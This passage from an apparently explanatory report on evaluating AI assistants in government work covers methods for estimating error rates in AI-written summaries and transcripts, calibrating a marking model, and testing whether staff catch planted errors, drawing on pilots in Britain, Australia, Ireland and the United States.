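The six interviewees without licences had seen no improvement, but colleagues would struggle to notice a saving of 24 minutes, which is only about 5% of a working day. Some participants also spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk, which may have been good for them without increasing their output that week. The evaluators could not compare participants' output before and during the pilot because they had collected no data from them before it began.

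The department's own publicity misled in the opposite direction. The blog post *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) lists accuracy as one of the trial's four aims. Its key findings start with the 72% of respondents who were satisfied, then cover time savings, popular uses and the groups that benefited. It mentions that the department observed tasks but omits the scores, including Copilot users' poor results on slides and in Excel. It also leaves out the fabrications and the lack of evidence on productivity.

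### Redbox and its stored conversations

The same department also evaluated Redbox, an assistant it ran itself and adapted from i.AI's code. Staff could upload documents and ask questions about them. *DBT*, the Department for Business and Trade's public record of how the tool worked, reports that the trial included about 200 people in February 2025, with around 50 using the tool each day.

The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and the Department for Business and Trade published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) on 28 September 2026. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department had by then renamed the tool DBT Assist and added specialised features.

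The plan for evaluating Redbox fixed one weakness of the Copilot study by surveying people both before and after they got access. It also included a week-long diary and a comparison of the two tools by people who had used both. However, Chivite-Matthews and colleagues included no observed tasks for Redbox in their published plan, even though they name the error rate as a critical question when a department deploys an AI tool.

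Redbox users could flag a response as incorrect or incomplete and explain the problem to the developers, which is better than asking people months later what they remember.

The developers' own tests could miss omissions. Redbox split documents into passages and scored how closely each one matched the user's question. To keep out irrelevant material, the developers set a high minimum cosine similarity score of 0.65, where 1 is the closest possible match. But a higher minimum also makes the search more likely to miss something like the social worker's letter in the benefits file. To measure how often that happens, the developers would need to check for relevant passages the search missed, as well as whether those it retrieved were relevant.

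Copilot's dashboard supplied counts of use, whereas the department stored a copy of every Redbox conversation, and members of the evaluation team could apply for access. They could have drawn 200 summaries at random and marked each one against the original document, counting fabrications and omissions in real work instead of fictional tasks. Only the person who uploaded a document could open it, so the evaluators would have needed that person's permission. They could have asked for the finished briefing at the same time, to see which errors remained.

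## Counting errors in what the assistant writes

In the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot, 22% of diary-keepers recalled a fabrication. This is a share of people, not of outputs, so it depends on how often the assistant was wrong, how many outputs each person saw and how good they were at noticing mistakes.

### Why recalled errors do not give an error rate

Suppose an assistant makes an error in a share *e* of its outputs, and users notice a share *d* of those errors. The chance that a given output contains an error and the user notices it is *e* × *d*. If each user receives *k* outputs, then:

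share of users who report at least one error = 1 − (1 − *ed*)^*k*

The Department for Business and Trade used Microsoft's dashboard to count actions, which averaged 72 per user. If each action is one output and 22% of users report an error, then *ed*, the share of outputs with an error that the user notices, is about 0.35%. The result would be the same whether the assistant erred in 1% of its outputs and users noticed 35% of the errors, or it erred in 5% and users noticed 7%.

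Across 1,000 users with 72 outputs each, users would notice about 250 errors in either case, so the survey result would be the same. They would miss about 470 errors in the first case and 3,350 in the second.

The share of surveyed users who report at least one error can also rise without the assistant becoming less accurate. If training helped users notice twice as many errors, the share would rise from 22% to about 39%. If the pilot instead continued until every user had received 500 outputs, it would reach 83%.

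The formula assumes that every output is equally likely to contain an error, that all users are equally observant and active, and that one error does not make another more likely. It also assumes that users remember what they noticed and never mistake a true statement for a false one. In practice, errors are more likely in some tasks than in others, and about a third of licence-holders did not use Copilot at all in an average week.

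The 0.35% is probably too low for this pilot. Most people filled in their diaries between 17 and 23 November, a little over halfway through, when the average user had taken perhaps 42 actions. Also, 22% of diary-keepers skipped the question, and 29% of those who answered yes, no or unsure had noticed an error. With 42 actions and 29%, *ed* is about 0.8%. If the error rate were 1%, users would have to notice 80% of errors, which seems optimistic. However, people who returned diaries were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the estimate.

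### Drawing a sample and marking it

To measure the error rate directly, evaluators need experts to mark a random sample of real outputs. For the benefits department in the earlier examples, this could work as follows:

1. List every case summary the assistant wrote in a given month, using the system's logs.
2. Draw summaries at random, instead of asking staff to send in examples.
3. Collect the full case file behind each summary and the instructions the caseworker typed.
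4. Ask an experienced caseworker to read the file and list the facts that matter to the decision, before seeing the summary.
5. Have the caseworker compare the summary with the file and the list, and record the type and severity of each error.

The fourth step is there to catch omissions, which a marker who starts with the summary is likely to miss.

The table below sorts errors into four types. The examples in the last column come from a 2024 trial at Australia's securities regulator, as quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*.

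| Type of error | Meaning | Example from a benefits file | Example from the regulator's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing in the source supports the statement | The family signed an instalment agreement | Analysis that did not come from the document |
| Omission | A fact that matters to the task is missing | The letter saying the office lost the mother's form | Much of a submission's commentary about the regulator |
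| Distortion | The source covers the point, but the output changes its meaning | The mother "may have" reported late becomes "reported late" | Legal professional privilege presented as a conflict of interest |
| Wrong attribution | The output credits a statement to the wrong person or document | A neighbour's allegation becomes the mother's admission | An attachment's recommendations listed as the submission's own |

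Sorting errors this way helps developers fix them. If most errors are omissions, the search may be failing to find the right pages, and telling the model not to invent things won't help.

Evaluators need to grade errors by severity as well as count them. Recidiviz, which builds software for criminal justice agencies, describes a three-grade system in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*. "Good" outputs have only the minor distortions a human notetaker might introduce. "Partial" outputs have significant inaccuracies that cause hassle or reduce trust but don't risk an adverse outcome. The lowest grade is "bad". Before each new stage of a rollout, the rates of bad and partial outputs must both meet a threshold, which gets stricter each time.

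Recidiviz gives an action item assigned to the wrong person as an example of a partial error, which is usually right. But if a probation officer was supposed to rearrange a man's appointment and the notes assign the job to the man instead, he could miss the appointment and get into trouble. It is safer to grade each error by its possible consequences in that case. In the benefits department, an error could count as serious if someone relying only on the summary might make a different decision.

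Evaluators should also score summaries that staff wrote without the assistant, mixed in unlabelled with the others, to get a human error rate for comparison.

### How many outputs to mark

The number of outputs needed depends on the expected error rate *p* and the acceptable margin of error *m*. For 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

number of outputs = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

A department that expects errors in about 9% of outputs needs to mark about 350 outputs to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 117 hours, or roughly three weeks of one expert's time. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many outputs.

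Serious errors are rarer, and finding none may be the most useful result. If 1% of outputs had a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A department that marks 300 outputs and finds no serious error can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. For samples of other sizes with no serious errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs.

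*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a British tool for which this limit matters. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. Its assistant summarises the evidence in each referral submitted through its online portal. The caseworkers who first look at a case can read the summary alongside the documents.

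The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, 15 redacted training cases and roughly 140 real cases, but Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. Even if none of the summaries of the 140 real cases had contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 2.1%. The team handles about 1,200 cases a month, so at that rate about 25 summaries a month would contain a serious error.

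Comparing the assistant's error rate with that of staff takes a much larger sample than measuring either rate alone. If the assistant gets 5% of summaries wrong and caseworkers get 8% wrong, evaluators would need to mark about 1,050 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller sample could still rule out a very large difference, which may be enough to decide whether a pilot should continue.

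An overall error rate can also hide a problem with one type of work. Suppose 90% of outputs are emails and 10% are case summaries, and that 2% of the emails and 12% of the summaries contain an error. The overall rate is 3%. A random sample of 350 outputs would include only about 35 summaries, too few to measure their error rate well. The department should draw a separate sample of summaries and, if it still wants an overall rate, weight each task's error rate by its share of all outputs. It should also take only a few outputs from each user, because one person's poor instructions could cause the same error many times.

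### Checking that the markers agree

Markers may disagree about whether a missing fact mattered or whether a paraphrase changed the meaning. A second expert should mark some of the same outputs, without seeing the first expert's marks, to measure how often markers disagree.

Suppose two experts mark the same 100 summaries. Each finds errors in ten, but only five of those are the same summaries. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good, but most of that agreement comes from the many summaries in which neither found anything. If each had picked ten summaries at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

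kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts should discuss the ten summaries they disagreed on, clarify the marking rules and try again on a new batch.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty summaries both experts missed. If all their findings were correct, the first expert caught five of the second expert's ten, or half. If the ten that the first expert found are also half of all faulty summaries, there are about 20 in total. Between them, the experts found 15, so they probably both missed about five. The real number may well be higher, because errors that are hard for one expert to spot are often hard for the other too.

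### The securities regulator's trial

Australia's securities regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), marked human and AI summaries against the same criteria. It hired Amazon Web Services to test whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The test ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024 and used Meta's Llama2-70B, which is now long out of date.

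Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that ten ASIC employees of varying seniority did the same task as the AI, with similar instructions. Reviewers then scored the human and AI summaries for coherence, length, and how well they identified references to ASIC, references to regulation, and recommendations.

The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The gap was much smaller for style than for content. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the AI scored 10 out of 15 for coherence, against 12 for the humans, but only 5 for identifying recommendations on how to regulate conflicts of interest. Someone judging the summaries by how well they read could easily have missed most of the difference.

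The instructions asked for references to ASIC, but one submission apparently had none. According to one of the assessors' comments, the human summary said so, while the AI summary included analysis from outside the document. A test set should therefore include some files that lack the requested information. In the benefits department, evaluators could ask for evidence of a repayment agreement in files that don't contain one.

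ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the AI summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". According to Amazon's draft report, released later, some of the summaries included incorrect information. Longo may have been describing a summary that was only bland, but senators could have concluded that the trial had found no false statements.

The five assessors, all ASIC employees, were not told that AI had written some of the summaries. After learning this, three said they had suspected it, so the marking may not have been fully blind. Information Age also reports that the testers had only a week to optimise the model and its instructions, and that other promising models came out during the trial. ASIC ended the experiment after seeing the results, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*.

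A summary could lose marks for being too long without containing anything false, so the score of 35 out of 75 is not an error rate. It also can't be used to judge an assistant in 2026, because models have improved a lot, but the trial's design would still work with a current model. ASIC's own staff also lost marks, scoring 61 out of 75.

### Notes of conversations

Justice Transcribe, the British probation service's note-taking tool, is used on a far larger scale. *Productivity improvement*, a National Audit Office case study published in October 2026, presents it as an example for other public bodies. The auditors identify five steps, from finding an opportunity for improvement to making the change part of normal operations. Measuring accuracy isn't one of them, though it would fit under the second, developing a solution that meets operational needs.

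The Ministry of Justice tested and piloted the tool in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The case study estimates that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year. Staff also reported that it produced better records. They may be right, since notes typed from memory after a day of ten appointments are probably not very good. But an officer who no longer remembers a meeting in detail would find it hard to notice what the notes have left out.

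In its early published results, the Ministry of Justice reported a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. Its later usage report, *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), counts over 1.2 million meetings summarised between 7 October 2025 and 29 July 2026. It assumes that each summary saved ten minutes and does not adjust for the summary's quality.

The Ministry of Justice had counted over 800,000 meetings by 2 June, so officers were using the tool for about 50,000 meetings a week that summer. If 1% of summaries had a serious error, about 500 a week would be affected. For example, a summary might say that a man has had no contact with his former partner when he told the officer that he had. Marking 350 summaries from a single week would cover fewer than one in 100.

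Markers should compare those summaries with the recordings, not the transcripts. Justice Transcribe turns speech into text, then summarises the text. If it transcribes "I haven't seen her" as "I have seen her", the summary can match the transcript perfectly and still be wrong. The Ministry would need to keep a random sample of recordings long enough to check them, with suitable privacy safeguards.

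Ireland's Courts Service checked transcripts by hand. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that the service found 585 word errors in more than 30,000 words of court audio and described this as a word error rate of 2.2%. But 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%, so the 2.2% may be an average of the rates for different recordings. Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents.

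Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It is a good measure for comparing transcription systems, but it counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not". At a word error rate of 2.2%, the transcript of a 5,000-word meeting would have about 110 errors. Perhaps none would matter, or one might reverse the meaning of a key answer.

British courts are also testing AI transcription. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, told Parliament in January 2026 that tests in the immigration and asylum tribunal had "evidenced strong accuracy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026). Anyone relying on that description would need to know the error rate and what counted as an error. The Ministry of Justice is also studying whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. Meeting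 them would be good evidence that its transcripts are accurate, but not that its summaries of probation meetings are.

Recent evidence from social care mostly describes the kinds of error that occur. Rowley, in *Scribe and Prejudice*, quotes a report that found some social workers had seen AI misrepresent people in ways that "could directly lead to harm", while others were less aware of the risks. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents, with significant risks for family justice. These accounts are a good reason to check a sample of records for errors, but they can't show how many records are wrong.

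Health researchers have gone further. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown, Dubois and colleagues, 2025), clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences of notes that language models had written from consultations. They found fabrications in 1.47% of those sentences, and found that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

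The clinicians rated 44% of the fabrications as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by 286 to 84. An evaluation that counted only fabrications would have missed most of the major errors. The results combine 18 versions of the system, some of which the researchers later improved, so they don't measure the accuracy of a finished product.

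Rates per sentence also look lower than rates per document. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication and errors occur independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes will have at least one. Errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the share would be lower. Evaluators should report the rate per document as well, because staff use whole documents.

The Home Office is one of the few public bodies that have published an error rate for an assistant they are using now. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. That result, Ireland's 2.2% and the clinicians' 1.47% measure such different things that they can't be ranked or averaged, so a department has to measure its own assistant on its own work.

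### Using another model as a marker

Experts would need about 1,670 hours to mark 5,000 case summaries at 20 minutes each. A second language model could check all of them against their source files for a small fraction of the cost. This makes it practical to look for rare errors, compare tasks and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the assistant.

The errors the marking model can find depend on what it is given to read. The DBS tool already checks automatically whether each response follows logically from the evidence and whether it stays close to the passages the search retrieved. Illingworth points out that if the search misses a page, the summary can still pass both checks and have working citations. To find omissions, the marking model needs the whole file and, ideally, an expert's list of the facts that matter.

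The marking model will also make mistakes, so evaluators need to calibrate it against experts. They should have experts mark a random sample of the outputs it flagged and a random sample of those it cleared, without knowing which are which. Here is an invented example with 5,000 summaries:

| Model's verdict | Summaries | Marked by experts | Experts found an error | Estimated number with an error |
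|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 150 | 93 (62%) | 372 |
| Cleared | 4,400 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 88 |
| Total | 5,000 | 300 | 96 | 460 (9.2%) |

The model flagged 12% of the summaries, but the calibrated estimate is 9.2%. The experts marked only 300 summaries, which took 100 hours instead of 1,670.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the summaries the model cleared. With three errors in a sample of 150, the true error rate among them could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%, or about 18 to 250 faulty summaries. Checking more of the flagged summaries would do little to narrow that range, so the experts should spend any extra time on the cleared ones, even though they will find few errors there.

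Evaluators should calibrate the marking model separately for each type of error if they can, because it may be good at catching invented dates and poor at judging whether a missing letter mattered. Ideally, it should be a different model from the one that wrote the summaries, since two copies of the same model may misread a passage in the same way. If the model also marks staff work, experts need to check a sample of that too, because a model that marks AI writing more leniently could make the assistant look more accurate than the staff when it isn't.

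## Testing whether staff catch the errors

Suppose the benefits department has reviewed a sample of its assistant's case summaries and found an error in 9% of them. The number of families who receive a wrong letter depends on how many of these errors caseworkers catch. Departments usually say that a human checks every output. A department can test this by planting errors in some outputs and counting how many of them staff accept.

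The claim also has legal weight in Britain. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, says that a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must provide safeguards. The ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A caseworker's signature on a letter shows that a human was involved, but a department needs to know how often its caseworkers catch errors to judge whether their involvement makes a difference.

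### Why people accept wrong outputs

Overreliance on an AI assistant is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says researchers first described this bias in aviation. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice, such as the invented instalment agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they also overlook problems the system fails to flag, such as the social worker's missing letter.

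A heavy workload probably makes this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that its effect may depend on the task. A department could test this in its own work by giving half the participants less time.

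Fluent writing may also discourage checking, since an invented sentence reads as well as a true one. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether generative AI makes automation bias more likely.

Correct outputs also build trust. A caseworker who has checked 40 summaries and found no errors has a fairly good reason to spend less time checking the next one.

Finally, checking can take too long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says that people defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify. A caseworker with a one-page summary of a ninety-page file can check a statement quickly if it links to the right page, but otherwise has to search the file. Links may not be enough if the model often fabricates. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for public administration, warns that such a model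 leaves its users with a lot of checking.

### Measuring acceptance and rejection

An output counts as accepted if staff use it without correcting its error, even if they change something else. Evaluators need two rates:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

needless rejection rate = sound outputs rejected ÷ all sound outputs

Suppose 100 caseworkers each review ten summaries, three of which contain a planted error. Together, they review 300 flawed summaries and 700 sound ones. If they accept 180 of the flawed summaries, the overreliance rate is 60%. If they reject 70 of the sound ones, the needless rejection rate is 10%.

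The overreliance rate alone could be misleading, because a caseworker who rejected every summary would score 0%, the best possible result. Someone who accepted 60% of all summaries at random would have the same overreliance rate as the caseworkers in the example, but would reject 40% of the sound ones.

Evaluators can then apply both rates to the 9% of summaries that contain an error in real work. For every 1,000 summaries:

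| | Accepted | Rejected or corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Sound | 819 | 91 | 910 |
| Total | 873 | 127 | 1,000 |

If each summary leads to one letter, the residual error rate is 5.4% (9% × 60%). In the test, staff accepted flawed summaries in 18% of all cases. That figure reflects the evaluators' decision to plant errors in 30% of the summaries, so it should not be reported as an estimate of real errors.

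The table also shows the cost of excessive caution. Of the 127 summaries that caseworkers rejected or corrected, 91 had nothing wrong with them.

An average overreliance rate of 60% can hide large differences between types of error. Perhaps 20 of the 100 caseworkers accepted an invented date, 70 accepted a change from "may have reported late" to "reported late", and 90 did not notice that the social worker's letter was missing. If half of the assistant's real errors are omissions and the other two types make up a quarter each, the overreliance rate for real work is 67.5%, and the residual error rate is about 6.1%. Evaluators should report overreliance separately for each type of error, and plant several examples of each.

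### Running a planted-error test

The benefits department could run the test as follows:

1. Choose closed cases in which experienced caseworkers agree on the facts that matter.
2. Have the assistant summarise each file, and correct the summary until experts find nothing wrong with it.
3. Make a second version of each summary with one planted error, based on the errors that experts found when they marked real outputs.
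4. Decide at random which caseworkers see which version, and ask a third group to do the same work without the assistant.
5. Give everyone the full file and the usual amount of time, and ask for a finished letter.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which version each caseworker saw check whether the error is in the letter.

Making two versions of each summary, one with the planted error and one without, separates the effect of the error from the difficulty of the file. Asking caseworkers for a letter is better than asking them "Is this summary correct?", because that question tells them to look for mistakes. Evaluators can also see from the letter whether a caseworker edited the style of a draft but left a false statement in it.

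### Experiments with caseworkers and other professionals

The most relevant experiment for a benefits department, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and showed the other 94 a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They controlled how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21. When models had produced several wrong answers to a question, they chose the most plausible one.

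Caseworkers averaged 49% without suggestions and 70% with them. But a wrong suggestion did a lot of damage, especially on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. These are the results for the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion for at least some participants:

| Difficulty | Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
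|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The last column is a calculation from the researchers' figures. On easy questions, caseworkers using a chatbot that is right 81% of the time would be about as accurate as those working alone, because 0.81 × 85.4% + 0.19 × 29.7% is about 75%. On hard questions, even a poor chatbot helps. The calculation assumes that caseworkers respond to a suggestion in the same way however accurate the chatbot is, which seems reasonable because Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with better and worse chatbots.

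The results for easy questions are less certain than they look, because there were only four. The researchers also classified questions by how well the unaided group had done on them. A question could count as easy partly because that group guessed well, which would exaggerate the fall from 75% to 30%. Still, the fall is so large that lucky guesses probably don't explain it.

The caseworkers also often ignored good advice. Those whose chatbots were right 96–100% of the time scored only 76%. Gosciak and colleagues consider this the larger problem as chatbots improve, and they are probably right for the questions they tested. But a department whose staff rarely make mistakes without a chatbot should pay more attention to the results for easy questions, where wrong suggestions can turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

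Much office work is more like editing a draft than answering multiple-choice questions. In an American simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately address the errors. Some therefore edited a flawed draft without fixing the error. Medical Economics adds that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

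People catch AI errors more often in some other settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

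The type of participant and task may explain some of these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a stronger effect used online workers with no stake in the result. But the Los Angeles caseworkers and the American doctors were professionals doing fairly realistic tasks, and they still accepted many errors. A department can't assume that expert staff will catch the errors, or that its staff will over-rely on AI at the same rate as people in another profession.

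Staff also can't see some failures in a single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was discriminatory. A bank employee can't tell from one woman's loan application that the AI rejects women more often than similar men. Planting errors tests whether staff notice mistakes in individual cases, so it can't replace a check for discrimination across many cases.

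### Whether training, warnings and source links help

People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional cases after 20 hours of training that covered this skill. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the six cases. The doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

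The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training helped. The doctors might have done even worse without it. The West Point result doesn't show this either, because cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training. A department could test a course by randomly assigning half its staff to take it before a planted-error test and the other half afterwards.

Warnings are easy to add, but Gosciak and colleagues say earlier research offers only limited evidence that they work. Warnings may also make people distrust correct advice. Suppose a warning on every summary reduces the benefits department's overreliance rate from 60% to 50% but raises needless rejection from 10% to 25%. For every 1,000 summaries, caseworkers would let through nine fewer errors but reject about 137 more sound summaries. The warning would look successful in an evaluation that measured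 only overreliance.

Source links make answers easier to check, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an assistant's answer with passages from its sources. They rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

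In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random. Doctors who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the passage. Even so, the result is a good reason not to count clicks on source links as evidence of effective checking. In the benefits department, a caseworker might follow a link to a real letter and accept the invented repayment agreement, even though the letter only offers the family one. Links help even less with omissions, because a summary can't link to a letter it doesn't mention.

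Explanations have similar limits. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased responses, though the estimates were very imprecise.

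Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation is more promising, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces overreliance. But a caseworker who reads ninety pages before seeing the summary saves little time. A department could reserve this method for its most serious decisions, or ask caseworkers to read only a few key documents first.

A checklist of common errors may be more practical. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts rarely noticed fabricated citation details in AI answers about research papers until they received a list of error types to look for. A list for benefits files might include "Is there a signed copy of any agreement mentioned?" and "Does the file contain evidence from anyone the summary leaves out?" The second question takes longer to answer, but it gives the caseworker a reason to look for omissions.

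An assistant could also present the case for both possible decisions. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, people who had seen its arguments for both answers were more accurate. None of these methods has enough evidence for a department to adopt it without running its own test.

### Why opinions are not enough

Interviews and surveys that ask staff to recall errors miss the ones they didn't notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants were unsure whether they had ever encountered a fabrication. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

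Confidence ratings have the same weakness. In the experiment with patient messages, 75% of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe, although nearly all of them sent at least one message containing an error. In Los Angeles, the correlation between how accurate caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was came to 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking managers is unlikely to help much if most of them can't confidently identify Copilot's outputs, as was the case in Australia's trial.

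Staff can also find a tool useful when it makes no measurable difference to their work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an assistant that drafted questions for people claiming unemployment benefits in Colorado and for their former employers. All eight officials in the trial said the assistant was useful, but they took almost exactly as long with it as without it, and blind reviewers saw no clear difference in quality.

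Interviews are still worthwhile after a planted-error test. An evaluator could show a caseworker a missed error and ask what happened. The caseworker might say that the link opened the wrong document, or that checking the summary would have meant missing a target for completed cases. These problems have different solutions, and evaluators can't tell them apart from an overreliance rate alone.

### Reliance after the first few weeks

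When staff miss errors, an assistant can seem more accurate to them than it is. Suppose 9% of summaries contain an error and caseworkers notice 40% of those errors. They will notice an error in 3.6% of summaries, so nearly half of caseworkers will notice none in their first 20 summaries. They may then check less, miss more errors and become even more confident. A pilot that lasts a few weeks could end before this happens.

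The evidence that reliance grows in this way is incomplete. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more in the past were more likely to agree with it again, but average agreement did not change significantly during the 45 questions. Some people may have been more inclined to agree from the start. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct AI suggestions to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced ones' from 80% to 20%. This shows how badly experts can do after a run of correct suggestions, but not how much of the fall that run caused.

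Experience may not teach people to be more careful either. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after working with it over several rounds and receiving an explanation of how it worked. The article argues that European law should require tests of human oversight.

The department can only find out by repeating the test. It could run it in the second week, at the end of the pilot and again six months later, using new files of similar difficulty. It should test the same people where possible and record who has stopped using the assistant. If sceptics stop first, overreliance among the remaining users can rise even though none of them has changed their behaviour. Use of the chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles experiment tended to decline during its own 14-week pilot, according to Digital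 Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

### Objections to planted errors

A department can't safely put errors into live cases, because a planted error could reach a real family, so the test needs separate files. Magesh and colleagues used 200 past claims in a secure system controlled by the Colorado agency, and excluded claims that any of the eight officials had originally handled. Their trial had no planted errors, but the same arrangement would work for a test that did. A department could also put test files into caseworkers' ordinary queues if it can reliably stop the resulting letters from being sent.

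Test files remove some of the pressures of normal work. The Colorado officials had no backlog to clear, which may have given them more time to think. Setting a realistic time limit and running the test alongside ordinary work would help reproduce these pressures.

Another objection is that people who expect a test are more alert. The Colorado trial provides some evidence for this. When officials wrote questions without AI during the trial, reviewers preferred their questions to those sent in the original cases by 56% to 26%. The officials may have taken more care because they were in a trial, but they may also have been better than average or benefited from having no backlog.

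A department shouldn't hide the tests from staff, but it doesn't have to say which files are part of them. It could tell everyone that planted errors may appear over the next three months and promise not to use the results to discipline individuals. The errors should be about as rare as they are in real work. If 100 caseworkers each reviewed 11 summaries, one of them flawed, the error rate would be about 9%. This would take little more time than reviewing ten summaries, three of them flawed, but the margin of error on an overreliance rate of 60% would be about 10 percentage points instead of 6.

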